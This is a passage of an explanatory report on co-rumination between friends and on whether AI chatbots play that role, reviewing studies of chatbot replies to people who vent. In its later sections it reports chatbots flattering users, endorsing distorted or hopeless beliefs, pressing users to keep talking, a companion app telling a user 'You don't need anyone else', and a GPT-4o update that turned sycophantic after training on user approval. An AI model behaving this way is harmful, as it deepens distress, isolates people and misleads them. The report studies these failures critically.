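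The experiment also doesn't test reframing without validation, because Nils and Rimé told every reframing listener, including the neutral ones, to insist that the companion's emotions were normal and legitimate. Each of these listeners also had a list of encouraging facts to use, which a friend rarely has ready. And a film about strangers is easier to see differently than a slight from someone Hanna meets every day.

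### Reframing real problems

*An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* (Batenburg and Das, 2014) found a similar result when people disclosed their own troubles. Participants described a stressful event, either expressing their emotions or reappraising the event themselves, and then received a reappraising message, a socio-affective message or no reply. Among those who had expressed their emotions, only the reappraising message reduced distress. They liked the socio-affective messages, but these reduced distress no more than getting no reply.

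Among participants who had already reappraised the event themselves, none of the messages made a difference. So if Hanna already says the party was probably just for the swimming club, Ruth doesn't need to persuade her.

In *When chatting about negative experiences helps-and when it hurts* (2020), Lee, Kross and colleagues cued some people in online chats about bad experiences to recount the upsetting details, and others to reconstrue the experience by thinking about it from a broader perspective. Those who reconstrued felt less bad and had a greater sense of closure than those who recounted. They also used "you" more often to mean people in general. A girl who says "you can't be friends with everyone", for example, is treating her own hurt as something that happens to most people. The experiment measured negative feelings and closure, so it doesn't show whether reconstruing makes the two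 people feel less close.

In Nils and Rimé's experiment, people felt about equally close to warm listeners who offered another view (6.43) and to those who didn't (6.50). This matters because a friend might fear that offering another view will seem cold.

*Co‐Regulation Within Adolescent Friendships* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a survey of 330 adolescents, aged 15 on average. They reported how much they and their friends co-ruminated and how much they helped each other see a situation differently (co-reappraisal). Adolescents who did more of one tended to do more of the other, and girls did more of both than boys. Girls' greater co-rumination was associated with more internalizing symptoms, and their greater co-reappraisal with fewer. Girls also had better friendships, and their greater co-reappraisal accounted for the difference. When the researchers controlled for co-reappraisal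 and gender, adolescents who co-ruminated more had worse friendships.

This is surprising, since most earlier studies found closer friendships among those who co-ruminated more. One explanation is that the benefits of reframing were attributed to co-rumination in those studies, because the two often happen in the same conversations. Friends who talk for hours about a problem probably do both, and a questionnaire that asks only about co-rumination can't separate them. The survey measured everything at one time, so good friendships may also make it easier to question a friend's view. Even so, the results give some reason to hope that Hanna and Ruth would lose little if they spent less time rehashing problems and more time reframing them.

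### The Dutch school trial

Vuijk and colleagues knew of no earlier programme aimed at co-rumination when they planned the Dutch school trial, called Happy Friends, Positive Minds. *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination* describes a plan to recruit 160 pairs of girls, aged 13 to 15, who were good or best friends at the same school. At least one girl in each pair had to score at least one standard deviation above the average on a short co-rumination questionnaire. Half of the pairs would take the programme, and the other half would get their usual lessons and care. The researchers would randomly assign pairs rather than single girls because one girl can hardly change how two people talk, and she might pass on what she had learned to a friend in the comparison group.

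The programme combines 14 weekly online lessons in mindfulness (paying attention to present feelings and thoughts without judging them) with an app that the two friends use together. It aims to make girls aware of how they talk to each other, balance problem talk with pleasant activities, and help them share in each other's good news. Girls also learn to keep a friend's bad feelings separate from their own. Vuijk and colleagues want the girls to keep confiding in each other so that they don't lose their closeness. The published goals don't single out offering a friend another interpretation, the skill that worked in the experiments, so the trial won't test it directly.

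The researchers planned to measure the girls six times, the last a year after the lessons end. According to ISRCTN's *The Happy Friends, Positive Minds cluster randomized controlled trial* (2023), the trial's entry in a public register, the main outcomes are now self-reported co-rumination, co-rumination in observed conversations, and depressive symptoms. Until December 2023 there were eight, including anxiety and friendship quality. The researchers shortened the list before the lessons were due to start, and having fewer main outcomes makes a chance finding less likely.

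The observed conversations matter because girls who have spent 14 weeks hearing about the risks of excessive problem talk may report less of it even if they talk about problems as much as before. The comparison group matters too, because girls chosen for their high scores usually score closer to average the next time. Without one, a school could easily mistake that drop for an effect of the programme.

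Vuijk and colleagues planned to finish their trial in July 2026 and do not seem to have published any results, so schools can't yet use it to judge whether the programme reduces co-rumination or depression. If the effect turns out to be small, one possible reason is that girls in the two groups attend the same schools, and many discuss problems with more than one friend.

The same researchers have planned a second, similar trial for girls aged 10 to 12. Hogeschool Rotterdam's *Effectiveness of an integrated, blended mindfulness- and psycho-education program* (2025) describes a design with up to 160 pairs of friends and lessons over two school years, from 2025 to 2027. The main outcome is self-reported co-rumination, the weaker of the two measures in the first trial.

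### Comfort, then another view

Nils and Rimé suggest that friends should begin with comfort and offer other interpretations later. Soon after an upsetting event, people ask for sympathy, which helps them bear the distress, and they aren't ready to change their minds. Later they may be more willing to reconsider.

In their own experiment, though, the students offered the positive view within minutes of the film and it worked, so the experiment doesn't show that the wait is necessary. But their companions had nothing at stake in the film, and someone with a real loss may take a quick reframing as a sign that the listener hasn't understood. The case for waiting therefore rests more on what people want after an upsetting event than on a direct comparison of early and late reframing.

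The first part is easy for Ruth because she already does it. She lets Hanna tell the whole story, asks what she needs to know to understand it, and says that anyone would be hurt. The harder part begins when she has heard everything. If she asks again what the girl said on Thursday, she'll get the same answer, but if she asks who else wasn't invited, she may learn something new. Hanna may also think of another explanation herself, which she would probably accept more easily than one from Ruth.

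The other view also has to be true, or at least possible. If the girl did leave Hanna out on purpose, Ruth can agree that it was unkind and still doubt that the rest of the class will do the same, since one girl's dislike is poor evidence of how thirty others feel. If Hanna rejects the idea, it is better for Ruth to leave it until the next day than to argue all evening.

Once Hanna has another way to see the party, she and Ruth can decide what Hanna will do on Monday and go downstairs to the film. If Hanna's father had died, Ruth might only comfort her for weeks, and none of these experiments shows how long that should last.

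Ruth can't judge how much she helped by how grateful Hanna is that night, because people in these experiments valued sympathy that didn't reduce their distress. She will learn more from whether Hanna tells the same story in the same way the next time she mentions the party.

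## Whether an AI assistant can be a co-ruminator

Suppose Hanna comes home from Ruth's at eleven and opens an AI assistant to finish a history essay. She types that she can't concentrate because a girl in her class left her out of a party. The assistant replies that this was cruel and asks what happened at school that week, so Hanna tells the corridor story again. It suggests that the girl may be jealous of Hanna's friendship with Ruth and asks whether the girl has done anything like this before, and Hanna remembers something from the spring. The assistant then goes through which classmates might take the girl's side and asks who worries Hanna most. At half past one Hanna is still typing about the girl and has added nothing to her essay.

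This looks like the evening in Ruth's bedroom, except that only one of the two has a problem, or a bedtime.

### Rose's five marks, applied to an assistant

An assistant can provide most of what Rose described. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) spent six months studying 18 American adults who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Eight kept diaries for four weeks, and their sessions, sometimes held while they cooked or worked, ran from fifteen minutes to four hours, which is enough time for frequent problem talk.

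An assistant also makes rehashing easy, because it can answer the fourth telling of a story as fully as the first. It can speculate in seconds about why the classmate acted as she did, although it knows only what Hanna has typed and, unlike Ruth, has never met the girl.

Some participants described dwelling on problems with a chatbot. One said that a chatbot's continued questions "really made me spiral worse", and that a later talk with a human therapist resolved what the chatbot had amplified. Another thought that her chatbot enabled her habit of dissecting every conversation, when she could have moved on much sooner.

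The remaining mark of co-rumination, mutual encouragement, is partly present. One participant complained that "every chat ends with a series of questions", and another that the chatbot "won't let you have the last word". A third told it to stop asking questions, and it sent one more message promising not to bother her. Preddy's coders ignored motive when they rated encouragement between friends, so an assistant's closing question also counts, and Hanna contributes by answering.

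The researchers recruited these 18 people because they relied on chatbots, so their memories can't tell us how often conversations go this way. The same people also described feeling less lonely and finding words for their feelings.

An assistant can't bring a trouble of its own. Friends can take turns, so Ruth hears about the party tonight, and next week Hanna may hear about Ruth's parents. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) draw the same contrast for flattery in *Alignment Without Understanding*. Two people can flatter each other, but between an AI system and its user, only the system flatters, because it has no social standing or emotional needs for the user to cater to.

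### Two ways to classify the conversation

One position is that Hanna and the assistant are co-ruminating, because co-rumination is a way of talking and their conversation has its features. Researchers already work much as if this were true. In the experiment by Tudder and colleagues, the listener discussed none of their own problems, and an assistant could follow the instructions for co-ruminating exactly. Observers rated the speakers as co-ruminating more than the listeners, but the researchers still called the whole conversation co-rumination.

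Problem talk between people can also be lopsided. Malamut and Andrews found that many pupils named a partner who did not name them back.

The other position is that Hanna is verbally ruminating to an encouraging listener. Rose's definition requires a relationship between two people, and an assistant isn't a person. *It Takes Two to Co-ruminate* is stricter because it required both friends to be ruminating, and an assistant has no rumination to rate.

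Speakers in that study also found their friend more supportive when both got stuck on the problem together, but not when only the speaker was stuck. This suggests that the second person's involvement matters. A conversation with an assistant might follow either pattern, depending on whether Hanna responds to the words on the screen or to the belief that someone is upset along with her.

*Reconceptualizing co-rumination* (2026) asks researchers to pay more attention to both people in the conversation, their goals, and whom people choose to co-ruminate with. Research on whom people choose could include new kinds of partner, such as AI assistants. But the focus on both people and their goals suggests a human partner, because a friend like Ruth has goals of her own, such as wanting Hanna to feel better and wanting to stay her friend.

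Taken literally, the definition supports the second position. But "verbal rumination" usually suggests a passive listener, and it understates how much the assistant adds. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), a study of single replies to distressed posts, takes a middle position, calling co-rumination a "useful analogue". It seems clearest to call an assistant's replies co-ruminative when they invite rehashing, speculation or dwelling. This describes their role in the conversation without implying that the assistant is brooding.

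The choice matters because it determines which findings about friends also apply to an assistant. Contagion doesn't apply in either direction, because the assistant won't lie awake feeling Hanna's humiliation and Hanna won't take on a friend's low mood. The route through solitary brooding could still apply, because it only requires Hanna to practise asking why it happened and who will drop her next.

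The benefits are less certain to carry over to an assistant. In Tudder and colleagues' experiment, co-ruminating raised stress for both friends, but the gain in warmth went mainly to the listeners. They rated their friend about a third of a point more responsive on a seven-point scale than listeners in natural conversations did. The speakers gained almost nothing (0.06 points), since they rated their friends as highly responsive either way. If the same held with an assistant as the listener, Hanna would still have the added stress, but there would be no friend to feel the extra warmth. That is a guess from an experiment on close friends, and Hanna may not already see an assistant as highly responsive, as she does Ruth.

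### How an assistant differs from a friend

Several of the differences remove something that ordinarily ends a conversation.

| Difference | Makes co-rumination | Why |
|---|---|---|
| It never gets tired | More likely | Ruth yawns eventually |
| It has no needs of its own | More likely | Ruth may want to talk about her own day |
| It is available at night | More likely | Hanna can start again at the hour when Ruth is asleep |
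| Nobody else is in the room | More likely | No brother comes in with a film |
| It has no shared life with her | More likely, mostly | It can't check the story or go to the party's next edition with her |
| It may remember earlier sessions | Either | It can reopen an old hurt, or point out that this is the fifth time |
| It has wide knowledge | Less likely | It can offer explanations that neither girl would think of |
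| Users can rewrite its instructions | Less likely | Hanna can ask it to disagree |

People often give the first two as reasons for confiding in a chatbot. One of Vecchione and colleagues' participants said that friends "get fatigued" if you are always complaining. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed 5,370 posts from eleven Reddit forums, four of them devoted to AI companions. One poster didn't want to burden friends, felt worse for keeping quiet, and had come to trust AI more than some of those friends. The posts come from people who chose to write about the subject, often fans of companion apps, so they are better evidence of why people confide in chatbots than of how many do.

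A friend's fatigue is unpleasant, but it also helps limit co-rumination. If Ruth sighs the fourth time Hanna describes a problem, Hanna learns that she has talked about it enough. If Hanna tells an assistant instead, that is a kindness to Ruth, but Hanna no longer gets the signal to stop.

The effect of talking to an assistant at night is harder to judge, because Hanna's alternative at midnight is more often lying awake than talking to Ruth. A reply that offers her another explanation could help her more than an hour of brooding, but a co-ruminative reply would give her new guesses to brood on. The interviews and forum posts can't show which kind of reply is more common.

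A chatbot doesn't share the user's life, and this shows most clearly in quarrels. Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, asked 17 Americans in their twenties, all with mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression, to design how a chatbot should behave in difficult emotional situations. One pointed out that a chatbot gets only "a small snapshot of what's going on". Another said that when ChatGPT agreed with him, he felt more confident confronting people and even invited them to ask ChatGPT themselves. A friend who knew both people might have heard the other side.

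But the same man described a chatbot telling him he was in the wrong, after which he apologised. So an assistant can disagree with someone without risking a friendship.

An assistant that remembered past conversations could signal that a user is repeating himself, as a friend might with a sigh. One study participant wanted the assistant to tell him when he kept raising the same problem, and another thought it should stop responding when the same question came up "again and again". These are wishes for a future system, and the study didn't test whether anyone would tolerate one that did this.

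People already rewrite their chatbots' instructions. Many of Vecchione and colleagues' participants had told theirs not to flatter them, and some asked for both sides of an issue. The researchers argue that this leaves the work to users, and that it is hardest when they are distressed. One of Liu and Ishfaq's participants had to explain what kind of advice would make her feel worse before she could describe her problem. A fifteen-year-old who is sure the classmate hates her is unlikely to stop and write an instruction telling the chatbot to question her.

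Companion apps can also present characters that seem to have feelings. Huang and colleagues cite research in which users felt obliged to a chatbot once they came to see it as having real emotional needs. To such a user the conversation would feel mutual, though only she could suffer from it. She might keep talking to comfort the character, a reason to continue that a plain assistant doesn't give her.

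### Arriving by way of a history essay

Hanna only wanted help with her homework, but many people go to chatbots to talk. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey of two groups of users, found that they mostly used chatbots to discuss personal concerns. Some described the chatbots as an empathic sounding board for venting and exchanging ideas.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that people commonly begin confiding in AI while using it for something else. A worker asks for help with a tense email and ends up complaining about the colleague, much as coworkers become friends by first doing a job together. They cite a US survey in which about a quarter of users had turned to AI for emotional support, and company reports that such conversations make up about 3 percent of the total. Both figures could be true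 if many people confide occasionally, between other tasks. One of Vecchione and colleagues' participants couldn't remember how she had started confiding in AI, and noticed only when she wondered why a conversation had upset her so much.

This matters for co-rumination because Hanna spends the evening on her problem with the assistant without ever deciding to, whereas she knows why she is going when she walks over to Ruth's house.

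Shi and colleagues also argue that one good experience changes where people turn next. Their main evidence is a study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among people assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3 percent and the preference for AI rose by 11.6 percent. Among those given open-ended topics, the fall was 5.4 percent and the rise 9.5 percent. Preferences hardly changed among people assigned impersonal topics, so familiarity with the chatbot alone doesn't seem to explain the shift.

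Twenty-eight five-minute conversations total 140 minutes, less than Hanna spent at Ruth's in one evening. The participants reported a preference, which the researchers acknowledge may not match what people do. The study also didn't sort the conversations into co-ruminative and other kinds. If the shift is real, what Hanna loses by it depends on what Ruth would have offered instead. On the night of the party, Ruth offered three more hours of the same conversation, and the two of them turned down a film.

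### The same night, with different replies

Hanna's conversation could have gone differently. She types that a girl left her out of a party. The assistant replies that anyone would be hurt, adds that it has heard only her side and can't tell why the girl did it, and asks who else wasn't invited. Hanna realises that only girls from the swimming club went. When she starts telling the corridor story again, the assistant points out that she has already told it and asks whether anything has changed since, but nothing has. It offers to help her work out what to say on Monday, suggests that she ask what Ruth knows about the guest list, and returns to the essay without asking more about the party.

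In this conversation, the assistant validates the feeling, gives Hanna something she can check, and sends part of the problem back to someone who knows the girl. This approach is easy to get wrong. The writer of one post that Huang and colleagues studied was crying to an AI character when it switched to standard crisis messages, which felt impersonal and made things worse. A reply that changes the subject too soon could strike Hanna the same way.

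Hanna might also insist that the girl has hated her since the spring. Du and colleagues describe research in which language models gave up a position when users pressed them without offering a better argument. Ruth can give way too, but on Monday she can see for herself how the girl behaves in the corridor. If the assistant gives way at midnight, Hanna is back in the first conversation, and the assistant has now agreed that she was right.

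## What assistants say to people who vent

Both of Hanna's midnight conversations are invented, so they can't show which one she is more likely to have. Chi and colleagues studied how a real model responds to people who are upset, partly with co-rumination in mind.

The researchers took posts from four Reddit forums, two for venting and two for advice. The 14,040 people who had posted in both kinds tended to use more all-or-nothing language in the venting forums and more tentative language in the advice forums. They then sampled 2,991 posts, about half of each kind. They left out any that used words such as "venting" or "advice", so that a model would have to respond to the content rather than a label.

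GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered each post three times: with no special instructions, after being told it was the writer's close friend, and after being told it was their licensed therapist. Two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each reply showed any of nine behaviours and how strongly, from 1 to 4. Both judges gave complete scores to 8,930 replies. The examples below are illustrations, not replies from the study.

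| Group | Behaviour | What it might look like in a reply to Hanna |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Emotional validation | "It makes sense that you're hurt." |
| Soothe | Calming | "You don't have to sort this out tonight." |
| Soothe | Esteem support | "You're a thoughtful friend." |
| Reframe | Another interpretation | "Could it have been a swimming-club party?" |
| Reframe | General psychological explanation | "Worries often seem bigger when we're tired." |
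| Reframe | Disagreeing with a moral judgement | "I don't think she did anything wrong." |
| Endorse | Agreeing with an interpretation | "She clearly wanted to hurt you." |
| Endorse | Agreeing with a moral judgement | "That was cruel of her." |
| Endorse | Raising the emotional intensity | "I'm horrified. What a betrayal." |

The behaviours are in three groups because replies that showed one behaviour in a group strongly tended to show the others strongly too. Nils and Rimé counted comfort and agreement together as socio-affective support, but in these replies Soothe and Endorse were almost unrelated (a correlation of .04). The warmth of a reply is therefore almost no guide to whether it also agrees with the writer's version of events.

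Most replies comforted the writer and offered another view. Each Soothe behaviour appeared in 80 to 93 percent of replies, each Reframe behaviour in 68 to 85 percent, and each Endorse behaviour in 19 to 40 percent. Based on these figures, Hanna's first reply would probably be closer to the second of her two conversations.

The true shares may be somewhat lower, because the judges' instructions were inconsistent. For several behaviours, the lowest strength rating describes a reply that doesn't show the behaviour. The sample answer given to the judges also marks agreement as present in a reply that only restates the writer's view.

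### Replying as a friend or as a therapist

Chi and colleagues compared replies written with the instructions to replies written without special instructions. They measured the shifts in standard deviations (SD), which show how large a shift is compared with the ordinary differences among replies.

| Group | Told to be a friend | Told to be a therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframe | −0.08 | +0.22 |
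| Endorse | +0.21 | −0.10 |

Both instructions made the replies more comforting. The friend replies also endorsed more and reframed slightly less, while the therapist replies did the reverse. The friend replies' increase in endorsement was small, at 0.21 SD. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average friend reply would score higher on endorsement than about 58 of every 100 ordinary replies, compared with 50 if the instruction had no effect.

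Friend replies agreed with the writer's interpretation 13 percentage points more often than therapist replies did, and with the writer's moral judgement 7 points more often. They were no more likely to raise the emotional intensity. A friend reply might calmly tell Hanna that the girl doesn't respect her, without any outrage that could make Hanna wonder whether the assistant was overreacting.

Posts that vented also got more endorsement than posts that asked for advice, by 0.31 SD, and more soothing, by 0.58 SD. After controlling for the posts' length, mood, topic and amount of conflict, the researchers still found a 0.23 SD difference in endorsement. But the two sets of posts came mostly from different people, and some of those who vented may have been treated worse and deserved more agreement. The gap in endorsement between friend and therapist replies was also wider for venting, so the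 most one-sided replies went to people who vented to an assistant playing a friend, which is close to what companion apps offer.

### What readers notice

Chi and colleagues checked the two judging models against people. Two raters from a university counselling programme scored 60 of the replies without knowing which instructions had produced them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the raters' agreement with each other was .80 for Soothe, .69 for Reframe and .40 for Endorse. With so few replies, the Endorse figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of .04 to .64. On Endorse, the models' agreement with the average of the two raters' scores was .63 and .65. These higher figures don't show that the models are better judges than the raters, because averaging two people's scores removes some of the quirks of each.

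The researchers also recruited 94 American adults online, each of whom read one post with its three replies and scored the same nine behaviours. Both experts had found an endorsing behaviour in 30 cases, and a majority of the lay raters noticed it in only 18 of them, even though the questions asked them to look for it. They noticed 86 percent of the soothing behaviours that both experts had found. They may have missed some of the endorsement because a sentence such as "She clearly wanted to hurt you" can come across as sympathy.

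The two experts often disagreed about whether a reply endorsed the writer's view, so the distinction may be unclear, and a lay rater who sees no endorsement isn't always wrong. But both experts agreed on the 30 cases, so those cases should have been among the clearer ones.

The lay raters also scored the helpfulness of each reply from 0 to 4. The averages were 2.73 for the ordinary replies, 2.87 for the friend replies and 2.78 for the therapist replies, and these differences could easily be due to chance. But the raters were judging replies to strangers. Hanna, at midnight and sure that she is right, might much prefer the reply that agrees with her.

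The study leaves open the questions that matter most for co-rumination. It covers only the first reply to each post, so it can't show whether an assistant would keep rehashing a problem with someone. Nearly all the results come from one model, although an earlier one, GPT-5.3, shifted in the same directions with differently worded instructions. Chi and colleagues also didn't measure how anyone felt after reading a reply. The last behaviour in the table is the closest to dwelling, because the judges had to mark it if a reply raised the emotional intensity or prolonged the focus on the distress. It appeared in 18.6 percent of replies, but the strength levels concern only intensity, so we can't tell how many of those replies prolonged the focus.

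### Gentle replies that confirm the worst

Some endorsement is hard to spot because the assistant is agreeing with users' views of themselves. In an example from *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a user says that being worn out so often makes them feel like "just a useless person". The reply suggests that the user may be "limited" and would do better to avoid situations that keep proving it.

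The reply accepts that the user is useless and recommends avoiding whatever might show otherwise, though it sounds considerate and includes practical advice. Han and colleagues call this implicit sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users more than is warranted. Between friends, it would resemble the self-verification that may draw some depressed people to gloomy talk.

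To test whether software could detect such replies, the researchers took 500 user messages and gave each one three replies: a harmful one that quietly confirmed the user's distorted belief, a neutral one, and a kind one that encouraged the user to question the belief. They matched the replies closely in length and wording because an earlier set of examples could be classified almost perfectly from background labels, such as where each example came from. On that set, a program given only these labels scored 0.995 out of 1, while the researchers' best program scored 0.935.

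On the matched replies, their best program got a macro-F1 score of 0.649, where a perfect program would get 1. An F1 score combines the share of flagged replies that really are harmful with the share of harmful replies that the program flags, and the macro version averages the scores for harmful and harmless replies. A third of the replies were harmful, so a program that called every reply harmless would get 0.40, and one that labelled replies by coin toss would get about 0.49. The best program could therefore partly distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones, but it was far from reliable. A method that only compared the wording of replies got 0.601, and a language model that judged replies against written criteria got 0.345, worse than calling them all harmless.

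This looks inconsistent with Chi and colleagues, whose judging models agreed fairly well with experts about endorsement. One likely reason is that Chi's replies came from a model answering posts, and some of the endorsement was plain, while Han and colleagues constructed their harmful replies to be subtle. Because those replies were constructed, Han's results can't show how often real assistants confirm a hopeless belief in this way, only that a check could easily miss it.

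### Changing the role, or checking the reply

Chi and colleagues recommend that developers treat comfort, reframing and endorsement as separate targets. This seems possible, because the therapist replies offered more comfort than the ordinary replies and less endorsement.

Chi and colleagues also advise developers to test how a role affects the content of replies as well as how close users feel. An app's designers might choose a friendly character because people enjoy talking to it, and unintentionally get more one-sided replies. Copying the therapist instruction isn't an obvious remedy, because users might believe they were talking to a licensed professional. A developer could leave out the job title and ask directly for the behaviours, such as offering one other explanation. Chi and colleagues didn't test that version.

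A fixed instruction isn't enough, because the amount of endorsement also depended on whether people were venting. The researchers therefore suggest checking each reply for strong agreement with an interpretation or a moral judgement, and adding a reframing step where needed. They haven't tried this either, and Han and colleagues' results suggest that the check would catch "She clearly wanted to hurt you" more often than a gentle remark about Hanna's limits.

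The check would also have to allow some agreement. If the girl told two classmates that she had left Hanna out on purpose, "That was unkind" is a fair reply, and continuing to look for innocent explanations would be wrong and annoying. Chi and colleagues make a similar point and suggest asking whether a reply treats an uncertain interpretation as settled or goes further than the user did.

### Comfort at every turn

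A single comforting reply does little harm, but an assistant may offer comfort every time the user writes. Pang and colleagues call it over-validation when a model validates too early, too often or without good reason. They gave models a large set of conversations and asked whether the next reply should validate the speaker's feelings. People's actual replies did so about 36 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 nano, given no examples, chose validation for about 69 percent of the turns, and Llama 3.1 8B for about 90 percent.

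Both are small models, well behind the current ones. Software classified most of the human replies as validating or not, so the 36 percent is approximate. Still, an assistant that validated nine turns in ten would respond to the third telling of the corridor story much as it had to the first. Pang and colleagues warn that such acknowledgements can become hollow. They got better results when a separate program decided when to validate and the language model only wrote the reply, though people were still better at judging the timing.

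Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026), in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, studied how support changes as a story comes out. They cut 472 Reddit posts into fragments and sent them one at a time to two small open models. Across 3,170 replies, one model gave advice in 59 percent and affirmed the writer's perspective in 56 percent, but taught the writer something, such as a fact or a skill, in only 11 percent. Both models taught less often as the writer's distress, estimated from each model's internal activity, rose.

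Star and colleagues call the affirming replies "validation", defined as affirming that a perspective is reasonable, which can include endorsement. Their software applied the label more often than human coders did, so the 56 percent is probably too high. Because the messages came from finished posts, the model's replies could not change what the "user" said next, even if the model asked to hear more about the hurt.

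Human supporters seem to vary their replies more than language models do. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark that compares the two in emotional-support conversations, reports that people moved between validation, reframing and encouraging the other person to act, while the models relied mostly on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. Raters still sometimes found the models more empathic, partly because people can be blunt or tired.

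### Longer conversations

*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models as therapists in whole conversations with 50 simulated patients. Each patient was played by another model, given a detailed life story to act out. A third model scored every conversation from 1 to 6 on criteria that clinical psychologists helped write, including whether the therapist understood the patient and adapted to them. Average scores ranged from 2.16 to 3.83, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Scores fell when conversations grew from 20 turns to 40, and were lower for patients with severe symptoms.

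These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The drop in scores over longer conversations could matter for someone like Hanna, who types for two and a half hours, but the scores don't show whether the assistant had started repeating itself, agreeing too easily or just losing track.

The psychologists who read some of the conversations criticised the AI for problems other than dwelling. One wrote that it "kept patients in their comfort zone" and avoided deeper emotional work. Another thought it encouraged dependence by producing all the solutions without first asking patients for their own ideas. An assistant that hurries Hanna towards a list of tips isn't co-ruminating with her, but she may still come back the next night with the same interpretation of the party because nobody has helped her examine it.

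The simulated patients may also have made the task too easy. They shared information quickly and accepted suggestions at once, while Hanna might answer every suggestion with another reason why the girl hates her.

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had simulated users with problems such as depression, anxiety and eating disorders talk to Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner. Replika supported or mirrored what the user had said in 90.9 percent of the 1,674 exchanges. It redirected the user in 3.3 percent and refused or set a limit in 1.4 percent. Software that labels emotions in text most often labelled the replies as curious (about 40 percent) or caring (about 21 percent).

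Juneja and Lomidze think the curiosity gets users to elaborate and keeps them engaged. Rose and colleagues similarly observed that questions and supportive remarks between adolescent friends drew out more talk about a problem.

None of Replika's replies in the social rumination scenario counted as harmful, compared with 15.2 percent of its replies overall. But the harms that Juneja and Lomidze describe are mostly cases in which the app goes along with something dangerous, such as self-harm, drinking or skipping meals. An app could ask an anxious user fifteen questions about an awkward lunch without doing anything like that. In the scenario where a depressed user withdraws from other people, 46.9 percent of replies were harmful. In one, Replika told the user, "You don't need anyone else." If Hanna believed that, she would lose Ruth, who may know who was on the guest list.

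### Questions that open a problem up, and questions that go over it again

Real conversations are the best evidence on whether assistants invite people to continue. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 47,000 turns. Users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI donated some of the conversations, and the rest came from 110 people who talked to GPT-4.1 weekly for four weeks. Software sorted each user message by the kind of vulnerability it showed, such as distress or a strongly held belief, and each reply by type, such as advice, validation or a follow-up question. The researchers then estimated how likely each system was to give each type of reply to each type of message.

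Replika tended to ask questions and offer warmth, while GPT-4.1 tended to give advice. When people expressed distress about themselves, Replika was about 22 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to ask a follow-up question. Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions. When their distress was about themselves, it increasingly set limits or referred them to outside help.

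On a simple view of co-rumination, that is good news, because the assistant was inviting less talk about the distress, but Chu and colleagues see it as a possible loss. They count follow-up questions as "corrective friction", which can make a person stop and think, and they worry that it fades as people keep using the system.

Both views can be right, because follow-up questions have different effects. "Who else wasn't invited?" can give Hanna a fact that changes her mind, while "What did she say to you again?" makes her go back over what happened in the corridor. Software that sorts replies by type would count both as follow-up questions, so a falling count could mean either that the assistant had stopped prompting people to repeat what happened or that it had stopped helping them think.

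Nobody seems to have measured that difference over a long conversation with an assistant, or counted how often an assistant returns to a hurt after the user has moved on to something else or answers a retold story as if it were new. Researchers could do this with the transcripts Chu and colleagues have, although these come from different kinds of users and the donated ones are conversations that people chose to share.

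Preddy's coders did much of this work for pairs of friends, and their method could be adapted to conversations with an assistant. A coder would note whether the user had already answered each of the assistant's questions, and whether each of the user's messages added a fact, another interpretation or a decision. In Hanna's first conversation, most of her messages after the corridor story would probably add only new guesses about who dislikes her. In the second, the swimming club would count as a new interpretation, and the plan for Monday as a decision.

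## Whether training for approval and engagement would produce a co-ruminator

If coders found that an assistant kept sending Hanna back to the corridor story, the habit could have come from training without anyone designing it. A company starts with a model that can continue any text and trains it on examples of good replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores new replies in their place.

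Engagement, meaning how long and how often people use a system, can enter this process too. A company can add users' reactions to the score, or try a new version on some users and keep it if they use it more. It can also make longer or more frequent use the goal of the whole product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether users like a reply among the company's training signals, and usage patterns among the things staff check in small tests before a release.

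The argument that such training would turn an assistant into a co-ruminator has four premises:

1. Approval or engagement shapes the model.
2. Co-ruminative replies score well on approval or engagement.
3. Training makes high-scoring replies more common.
4. Other training and oversight don't cancel the effect.

The conclusion needs all four, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Approval and engagement as forces on the model

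The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people. OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and reinforcing negative emotions comes close to dwelling on them. OpenAI's staff had noticed a problem by Sunday and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

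OpenAI said in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to its longer account, the update added a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to how recent the model's information was. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

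Approval affected the release decision as well as the training. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, so the explanation can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It does show that users' approval can contribute to a harmful change in a widely used assistant, and that approval in a release test can let that change through.

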